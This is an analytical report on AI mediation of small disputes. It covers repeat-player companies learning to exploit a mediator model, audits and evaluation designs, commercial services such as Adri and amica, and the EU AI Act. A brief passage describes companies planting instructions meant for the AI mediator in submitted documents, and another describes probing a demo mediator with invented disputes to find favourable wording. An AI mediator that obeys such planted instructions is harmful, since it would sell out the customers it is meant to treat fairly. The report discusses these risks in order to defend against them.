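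Mass claims are a real problem for companies. Atlantic Legal Foundation's *ALF Urges Supreme Court To Enforce Arbitration Agreements* argues that law firms can file thousands of nearly identical claims and use the filing fees alone to force a settlement. Class Defense Blog's *Ninth Circuit holds that arbitration agreement adopting New Era's mass arbitration rules* (2024) says the Ninth Circuit's ruling rests on New Era's unusual rules and shouldn't affect most businesses.

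The narrow reading may be right as law, and the court judged the rules without finding that arbitrators had ruled unfairly. The case is still a useful warning for AI mediation because of the unequal access to records. A mediated settlement doesn't bind the next customer, but a company that has seen a thousand proposals from the same AI mediator knows better what to expect than a customer who has seen none. The company gets this advantage just by keeping its files, even if no rule favors it.

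### One model in every case

Human mediators differ, so a company that learns how to get a good proposal from one can't assume the same approach will work on the next, and a mediator who keeps seeing it may become suspicious. If one AI model handles every case, three things change.

**Consistency.** The model will tend to respond to similar arguments in similar ways, though not perfectly, because language models are sensitive to small changes in wording (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*). This sensitivity makes the model harder to predict from one case, but a repeat player can compare average results across many cases to look for wording that helps. If proposals in similar cases have a standard deviation of $50, a company would need about 63 cases with each of two phrasings to have an 80% chance of detecting a $25 difference in the average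 proposal.

A company might be able to run such a comparison without real customers. If the operator offers a demonstration version of the mediator, or the company knows which model it runs on, the company could invent thousands of disputes and try different openings, arguments and delays in them.

Because an AI mediator responds uniformly across cases, a tactic that works on it once should work against every customer the company faces. But the operator can also correct a weakness for everyone with one update, which is impossible with a panel of human mediators.

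The claim that companies will exploit AI mediators in this way is an inference from their long-standing advantage in arbitration and from simulations like those of Cosentino and colleagues, in which the final deals between AI agents depended heavily on the opening offers. The arbitration studies observed human arbitrators, and none shows a company learning to manipulate software. The inference still seems fairly safe, because a company wouldn't need to do anything unusual. Many businesses already test different wordings of their advertisements, and an employee who did the same with settlement offers might consider it ordinary good practice.

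A company might also submit documents containing instructions meant for the AI mediator. The operator should ensure that the mediator treats everything in a submitted document as evidence and never as an instruction, and should have security specialists test this regularly.

### The $100,000 opening offer

Suppose a customer opens by claiming $400 for a faulty tablet, and the AI mediator proposes the midpoint of the parties' opening positions. If the company opens at $200, the mediator proposes $300. If the company learns to open at $0, the mediator proposes $200. Over 1,000 such cases that settle at the proposed amount, the lower opening saves the company $100,000.

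The customer can't do the same. Her receipt is for $400, so she would look dishonest if she opened by asking for $600, while the company can deny all responsibility without seeming unusual.

Settlement rates might well stay the same. Suppose she has a 75% chance of winning the full $400 in court and would spend $120 on the case, so that suing is worth $180 to her. She would still be right to accept the $200 proposal if nothing higher was available. Her gain from settling has fallen from $120 to $20, but an evaluator who looked only for settlements below BATNA would find nothing wrong.

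Even if many customers refused, the tactic could save the company money. Suppose the company loses $400 on average when a customer sues, including its own costs, and 80% of customers accept $300. If everyone who refuses sues, the company's average cost is $320 per case. With the $200 proposal, its average cost is lower than that as long as more than 40% of customers accept. In practice the threshold would be below 40%, because some customers who refuse will never sue.

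A language model acting as a mediator might drift towards the middle of the parties' opening positions, because compromise is common in the human negotiations it learned from. No competent developer would knowingly program it to do this. The model might also treat a firm refusal as a sign of a strong case. The developer would not find either tendency by reading the model's instructions.

### Proposals based on the merits

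The most direct remedy is again to base suggested amounts only on shared evidence and the law. If the receipt, the repair history and consumer law support a settlement of around $300, the mediator should suggest about $300 whether the company opens at $200 or at $0. An evaluator can check this by rerunning the case with only the opening offer changed.

This should stop the company from gaining through its opening offers, but the company could try to gain through its evidence instead. It might learn that a one-page technician's report blaming the customer lowers proposals by $60, and start to produce one in every case. The customer has no technician to write a competing report. As Galanter's theory suggests, a repeat player can prepare for a dispute long before it starts.

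Unlike any customer, the operator also sees every case, so it can compare a company's documents and notice that 300 technicians' reports contain the same two sentences. It should do this in an audit outside the mediation, so that the mediator doesn't use confidential material from one customer's case in another's. If the audit finds a template, the operator can require the company to show what the technician actually inspected.

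### Audits by number of earlier cases

An operator can also check its case results for signs that a company is learning to get better outcomes from the mediator. For every case, it would record how many disputes the company had already brought to the same mediator, what an independent expert thought the claim was worth, and how much the customer got. If customers get 75% of the expert's figure in a company's first fifty cases and 60% after its five-hundredth, that could be a sign of such learning.

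The audit should compare each company with itself over time. If it compared large companies with small ones, all the rival explanations for Colvin's results would apply to its findings too. A change within one company could also have several causes, but each should leave different evidence.

| Possible cause | What the audit should find |
|---|---|
| The company has always had better lawyers | An advantage from the first case that doesn't grow |
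| The company now pays strong claims before mediation | Experts value the remaining claims lower, but customers get the same share of that value |
| The company has become better at mediation in general | The advantage grows and survives a change of AI model |
| The company has learned this model's habits | The advantage grows, then shrinks when the operator changes the model |

The experts should value a random sample of cases without knowing which company is involved or how each case ended. The audit should also include customers who dropped their claims or reached an impasse, since a company might improve its average by driving away the most determined customers.

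Small changes are hard to detect. If customers' shares have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the operator would need about 565 early cases and 565 late ones for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point fall. Audits therefore suit large companies, which also have the most opportunity to learn. Audits detect a problem only after it has hurt people, so they can't replace tests before release.

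### Publishing results and sharing what customers know

Colvin's study shows the value of compulsory disclosure. California's law requires providers to publish the employer's and arbitrator's names, the dates, the amounts claimed and awarded, and the fees, but not the employee's name. A similar law for AI mediation could also require providers to publish the AI model's version and the number of earlier cases. Because mediation is confidential, the operator could publish averages for groups of at least 20 cases rather than individual settlements.

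The parties in Colvin's data left out the employee's salary about 61% of the time, and nothing in the data showed how strong a claim was. An AI mediation service should include the experts' valuations from its audits in the figures it publishes. Without them, a company that faces many weak claims will look unfair, and one that underpays strong claims may look normal.

Statistics help a customer only if someone turns them into advice. Advicenow's *Why the "haves" come out ahead* explains that Galanter considered whether the "have-nots" could bring about reform by acting together. Specialist lawyers already do some of this work, and *Arbitration Nation* (2022) reports that law firms that repeatedly represent plaintiffs also do well in arbitration. Hardly anyone will hire a lawyer over a $400 tablet, but a consumer group could collect customers' experiences and tell the next customer, for free,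 that the company usually offers $0 at first and often pays $300.

Past settlements can mislead, because a customer who learns that most people got $200 may conclude that $200 is fair. The service should show what the claim is worth on the evidence alongside what others accepted. Shared information also can't correct a mediator's bias towards companies. In Egan and colleagues' model, even a well-informed investor faced a pool of arbitrators that competition had shifted towards the firms.

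### Who pays and who chooses

Paying mediators more won't make them independent if the company still chooses them. Egan and colleagues estimate that doubling arbitrators' pay would lower the average award by $45,000, because arbitrators would compete harder to please the firms if each case paid more. Letting each side strike more candidates would also hurt investors who don't know whom to strike. Both reforms would help investors who were as well informed as the firms.

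How an AI mediation operator is chosen therefore matters more than the size of its fee. Companies could pay a fixed charge per dispute into a common fund, and a court or consumer agency could assign each case at random to one of several approved operators. An operator would then gain nothing by pleasing a particular company. Random assignment would also make it harder for a company to learn how any one model tends to respond, provided the operators used models from different developers.

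This arrangement needs a public body willing to run it, and companies may resist paying for a mediator they can't choose. A weaker version would let the company choose the operator but require it to sign a multi-year contract with no discount for low settlements and no right to leave early. That reduces the pressure on the operator until the contract is up for renewal.

Merits-based proposals and independent assignment seem the most valuable of these remedies because they remove the reward for exploitation instead of relying on detecting it. Audits are necessary to check whether they work. Published statistics and shared advice are cheaper and worth having, but probably not enough by themselves.

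### Testing with a company that learns

The matched disputes described earlier measure fairness within a single case. To test whether a mediator becomes less fair as a company gains experience, an evaluator needs a simulated company that keeps a record of its earlier cases.

1. The evaluator writes 1,000 small disputes, each with a known value on the merits and a known BATNA for the customer. A fixed program decides what each customer accepts, and no customer remembers an earlier case.
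2. The simulated company keeps a record of its openings, arguments, documents and delays, and of what it paid each time. Before each new case, it uses the record to choose the approach that it expects to cost least, but sometimes tries something new. A language model writes its messages.
3. A second company faces the same disputes in the same order, with its memory wiped after every case.
4. The evaluator compares what the two companies pay in the last 200 disputes, including the cost of cases that don't settle. If the company with a memory pays $240 on average and the one without pays $290, learning is worth $50 per case.
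5. The evaluator repeats the whole run at least ten times, because a company may find a good tactic by luck in one run and miss it in the next.

The evaluator should first test a mediator deliberately programmed to split the difference. A company that learns properly will discover that it should open at $0. If it doesn't, it is too weak a learner for its results to show that any other mediator is safe.

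On $400 claims, an operator might require that the company's advantage from learning stay below $10 per case and stop growing by the end. The evaluator should also check how the company gained. Its costs may have fallen without harm to customers if it learned to pay strong claims promptly. But if it learned to delay replies until customers gave up, the mediator needs a reply deadline.

The evaluator could also replace the mediator's model halfway through and measure how much of the company's advantage remains. In a second variation, customers would get advice from a service that also remembers earlier cases, which would show how much shared information helps.

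A mediator trained on past settlements needs a longer test, because the low settlements a company gets this year would shape what next year's mediator treats as normal. The evaluator should retrain the mediator on the first 1,000 results, run another 1,000 disputes, and check whether it now proposes less for claims of the same value. If it does, the operator should train it on the experts' valuations instead.

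## Company documents: which safeguards AI mediation services describe

Companies and at least one government already offer software that mediates real disputes. Their announcements and help pages show which safeguards they tell customers about, but these documents are weaker evidence than a trial or a court filing because a company chooses what to put in its press releases. The figures below are the companies' own claims.

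### Three services

Dyspute.ai, a New Hampshire company, relaunched its AI mediator, Adri, in January 2026. Adri costs $299 per mediation and is meant for two-party disputes under $25,000, according to LawNext's *Dyspute.ai Launches Adri V2, a 24/7 Asynchronous AI Mediation Platform* (2026). Each party has a private intake chat with Adri and approves a summary for the other party to read. Adri then makes the first settlement proposal. The parties can vote on up to 15 proposals over seven days or make each other direct offers. They sign any agreement on the platform.

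An early version of Dyspute.ai's mediation platform ran without a human. Testers said they would be more comfortable with a human involved, so the company rebuilt the platform and now sells it to mediation providers, founder Renee Jackson explains in Mediation Magazine's *Meet Adri*. The provider's own mediator can read everything, including the private chats, and decides when to step in. Jackson expects mediators with hundreds of cases to leave the smooth ones alone, but a case would also look smooth if a frightened tenant accepted the first proposal.

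Each party can see how the other voted on a proposal. Human mediators often keep such votes secret unless both sides accept, because a lone acceptance reveals a party's limit. Suppose Adri proposes $1,200 in the deposit dispute, and the tenant accepts but the landlord refuses. The landlord now knows she would take $1,200, and he may have 14 more proposals to get a lower figure. Adri also bases its first proposal on both private chats, so a tenant who mentions that she needs the money by Friday might be offered less.

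Adri does no legal analysis. Providers have asked for a score showing how strong a claim is, but Jackson worries that language models are too optimistic and that a party might rely on a prediction that it will win. The worry is reasonable, but without legal analysis, a tenant who underestimates her claim gets no legal information that would show her the mistake.

Levelheaded, a mediation company in Denver, offers the AI services Keel and Resolution.inc. Resolution.inc opened to businesses in October and handles disputes such as refunds and unpaid bills. According to its launch announcement (Resolution.inc, 2026), each side privately sets the terms it would accept, the software looks for an overlap, and a deal becomes final only when both sides accept it. Either side can ask for a human mediator. An AI agent can take part on a party's behalf, but agreements above a certain amount need individual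 confirmation.

The announcement doesn't explain how the software chooses a figure within the overlap. If the software took the midpoint, it would again offer only $950 to the tenant who underestimates her claim.

Australia's amica is a public service for separating couples. National Legal Aid developed it with federal funding, according to The New Daily's *AI eases divorce pain* (2025). Each partner enters details of the relationship and its finances. The software then suggests a division based on what similar couples agreed and how courts generally handle such disputes, according to the government's *New 'amica' online service to assist couples to separate amicably* (Family Relationships Online).

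A free one-sided version, amicaone, gives one partner an estimate without involving the other or asking for identifying information, according to the Legal Services Commission of South Australia. This comes close to private reality-testing, because a wife can learn roughly what she might be entitled to before her husband knows she is thinking of leaving, as long as he doesn't monitor her phone. But the estimate depends on what she enters, so it will leave out any bank account he has hidden from her.

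### What they state about each safeguard

In the table, "not stated" means that the announcements, interviews and help pages described here don't mention the point.

| | Adri | Resolution.inc | amica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the process | An AI mediator, usually through a mediation provider | Software that matches the parties' terms | Software that the couple uses together |
| Who pays | $299 per case, or a provider's subscription; how the parties split it is not stated | Not stated | Federal funding; free or low-cost options for people on low incomes |
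| Human mediator | Can watch and step in | On request | Not stated |
| Screening | Scores messages for abusive language; questions about fear not stated | Not stated | Suitability checklist; people who may be experiencing family violence should not use it |
| Private sessions | Private intake chat and feedback | Each side sets its terms privately | Separate one-sided version |
| Reality-testing | No legal analysis | Not stated | Suggested division of property |
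| Withdrawal | May reject proposals; leaving early not stated | May reject proposals; leaving early not stated | No duty to accept an invitation; leaving later not stated |
| Duty to terminate | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Legal advice | Not stated | Not stated | Directs users to legal help |
| Time before signing | Up to seven days to negotiate; no minimum stated | Seven days to answer an agent's invitation; no minimum stated | No minimum stated |

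A service may have a safeguard that it doesn't advertise. A mediation center that uses Adri might interview both parties before inviting them, and Levelheaded's mediators may screen for threats out of professional habit. The full terms of service may contain a right to leave. Anyone choosing a service should therefore ask the company about each safeguard marked "not stated" before assuming it is missing. Some safeguards, however, are of little use unless the parties know about them. A mediator can apply a stopping rule that the parties haven't read, but a tenant who doesn't know she may leave is unlikely to do so.

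The screening entries also differ considerably. Adri's scoring of abusive language would catch an insult typed into the platform but not a threat made by phone. amica's *Common questions* tells people not to use the service if they think they might be experiencing family violence, so it relies on users to recognize their own situation. The advice is clear, but it doesn't help people who don't think of what happened to them as violence, which is why family mediators ask about specific acts.

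amica has a safeguard that the private services don't describe. amica can generate an application for consent orders, which the couple files with a court. Under Australian family law, the court should make property orders only if they are just and equitable, so a person outside the software has a chance to notice a very unequal division.

Companies appear to provide much of Levelheaded's income. Stanford Law School's index of legal technology lists corporate legal departments as Levelheaded's target market and subscriptions and services as its sources of revenue. Nomad's *Resolving Issues at Your Property* refers both owners and residents to Levelheaded, the property company's "trusted partner", for a free 15-minute consultation. Free help is useful to a tenant who can't afford a mediator, but an operator that depends on landlords for repeat business has a reason to please them.

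### Mediation written into a contract

9to5 Docs, a company that supplies legal templates to startups, now uses Adri as the default mediation provider in all its agreements that include a dispute-resolution clause. If mediation fails, the dispute goes to arbitration with New Era ADR.

Most people leave a template's defaults alone, and few people read a dispute clause closely when they start a job. Suppose a startup hires a freelance designer using a template that names an AI mediator by default, and later refuses to pay her last invoice. The startup chose the template, and she agreed to the AI mediator before any dispute arose. If she is afraid of the founder, or simply wants a human mediator, the contract may give her no easy way to ask for one.

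The clause also changes her BATNA, because if she rejects every proposal, she faces a private arbitrator where she might have had a small claims judge. The Ninth Circuit refused to enforce New Era's mass-claim rules against Ticketmaster's customers. Those rules shouldn't matter in a single dispute over an invoice, but an AI mediator that helps her value her claim would still need information about New Era's fees and procedures.

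Dyspute.ai's relaunch announcement describes this arrangement as a "clear, pre-defined resolution pathway". A predictable procedure helps both sides, particularly if the alternative is an expensive lawsuit. But the template would be fairer if it let either party choose a human mediator once a dispute had begun and allowed small claims to go to court.

### Resolution rates and speed

Levelheaded reports that its mediators have handled more than 3,000 cases since 2023. Of those that reached a mediation outcome, 81% were resolved, in an average of 12 days. That resolution rate is about the same as the 80% that Stephen Goldberg gives for mediation in general.

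The percentage leaves out cases that never reached an outcome, perhaps because the other side didn't reply or someone gave up. If people opened 1,000 cases and 600 reached an outcome, a rate of 81% would mean 486 resolutions, fewer than half of the cases opened.

Even a complete resolution rate wouldn't show how well each party did. Suppose two services each settle 81 of 100 disputes like the tenant's. Tenants average $1,350 with the first and $950 with the second. Tenants using the second service get $32,400 less in total, and the average tenant does worse than she would have by suing, but both services can advertise the same rate. The second may well be faster too, because a tenant who underestimates her claim has less to argue about.

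Levelheaded also reports one case that went from first contact to signature in four minutes. At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, a person can read fewer than 1,000 words in that time, and it isn't long enough for private screening, a comparison with court and a call to an adviser. The speed could be harmless if, for example, the parties had already agreed on a small refund and needed only the paperwork, but an agreement this fast especially needs a cooling-off period.

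At one property firm, more than half of agreements now close through Levelheaded's software without a human mediator, and Levelheaded says satisfaction has risen on both sides. *Morgan Tregenza*, Silicon Flatirons' profile of the founder, describes the company's approach as "human-guided". Both descriptions can be true, since a human may design the process or handle the difficult cases, but a tenant should know whether a human will mediate her case.

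These figures would be more useful:

- how much tenants, customers or employees received compared with an independent expert's valuation of their claims
- the share of settlements worth less to the weaker party than her BATNA
- the number of cases opened, abandoned, paused over a threat and passed to a human
- results for companies with many earlier cases and for those with few

Levelheaded probably has enough cases to start measuring how often settlements fall below the weaker party's BATNA. If the share were about 10%, valuing 200 randomly chosen settlements would estimate it to within about four percentage points. Dyspute.ai's pilot programs are only beginning to produce data, and Jackson hopes to have a meaningful amount this fall. She eventually wants to show courts that Adri works at least as well as a human mediator. For a fair comparison, the company would need to measure what each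 side got as well as how many cases settled.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on AI systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems that help a court research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and systems "used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution". Under a recital, the dispute resolution systems count as high-risk only if the outcome of the procedure has legal effects for the parties.

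According to Wolters Kluwer's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (2026), the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count mediation as alternative dispute resolution, but AI systems used in it would typically not be high-risk because the outcome doesn't bind the parties by itself. Those used in arbitration usually would be, since an award is enforceable.

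This is sensible for a proposal that a party can ignore, but less so for a service that takes people from intake to an electronic signature, because a signed settlement is a contract. The draft leaves legal effects to each country's law, so a service whose settlements become enforceable might still qualify. SCC Arbitration Institute's *Joint Letter Arbitration Institutions EU AI Act Consultation* (2026), sent in July, asks the Commission to attach the high-risk label to AI that a tribunal uses "in the exercise of its adjudicative function". The arbitration bodies worried that duties would fall on institutions that only administer cases. But a mediator doesn't adjudicate, so that wording could put AI mediators further outside the category.

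The risk category also depends on what the software does. In the European Commission's examples for courts, a system that drafts small-claims decisions is high-risk, while a chatbot that explains deadlines is not. By analogy, an AI mediator that tells the tenant what a court would probably award her is closer to the high-risk category than one that only looks for an overlap between two figures. A developer could therefore avoid duties by leaving out such reality-testing, which would be bad for weaker parties. On the other hand, someone should have to test software that values people's legal claims.

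Human involvement doesn't by itself take a system out of the high-risk category, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, so Dyspute.ai couldn't claim an exemption just because its mediators have a dashboard.

If an AI mediator is high-risk, its developer must manage its risks, test it, document how it works, build in human oversight and complete a conformity assessment before selling it. Managing risks should include finding out how often the system misses a threat. A mediation center that uses the system must follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs.

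These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems such as an AI mediator. A system on the market by then must meet them only if its design changes significantly. However, such a system must comply by August 2, 2030, even if its design does not change, if it is intended for public authorities, according to the transitional rules in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

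The Omnibus left other duties in place. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026), the Act's transparency rules have generally applied since August 2, 2026, and its prohibitions were already in force. Any service, high-risk or not, must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious. A preparation tool like Bergen and Kraus's, which disclosed that it was an AI only when asked, would probably break this rule if a company offered it in the EU.

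One prohibition covers AI that exploits someone's age, disability or economic situation in a way likely to cause significant harm. It might apply to a mediator that looked for desperate tenants and pressed them to settle, but a loss of $150 per tenant would probably not count as significant harm.

### Services that may fall outside

Besides ordinary mediation, several kinds of service seem likely to escape the high-risk duties:

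- **A party's own AI agent.** The draft excludes AI that parties and their lawyers use, so a landlord's negotiating agent isn't covered, however much better it is than the tenant's.
- **A company's complaints chatbot.** The draft defines alternative dispute resolution as involving an impartial body, which a shop's own refund software is not.
- **Tools for tone and paperwork.** The Act exempts systems that only polish finished work. Adri's option to remove hostile language from an offer might qualify, unless it also softens threats to sue.
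- **Services with no link to the EU.** amica, for example, serves couples under Australian law.

The EU AI Act applies to providers that place AI systems on the EU market, even if they are based outside the EU, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. Dyspute.ai would therefore have to consider the Act before selling Adri to a mediation center in Dublin.

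Consumers may get more protection from Directive 2025/2647, whose notice and human-review rules apply from September 2028 and don't depend on whether a system is classified as high-risk. That classification remains unsettled. The guidelines were still a draft in early September, with no timetable for adoption, and even the final version won't be binding, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026). Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.
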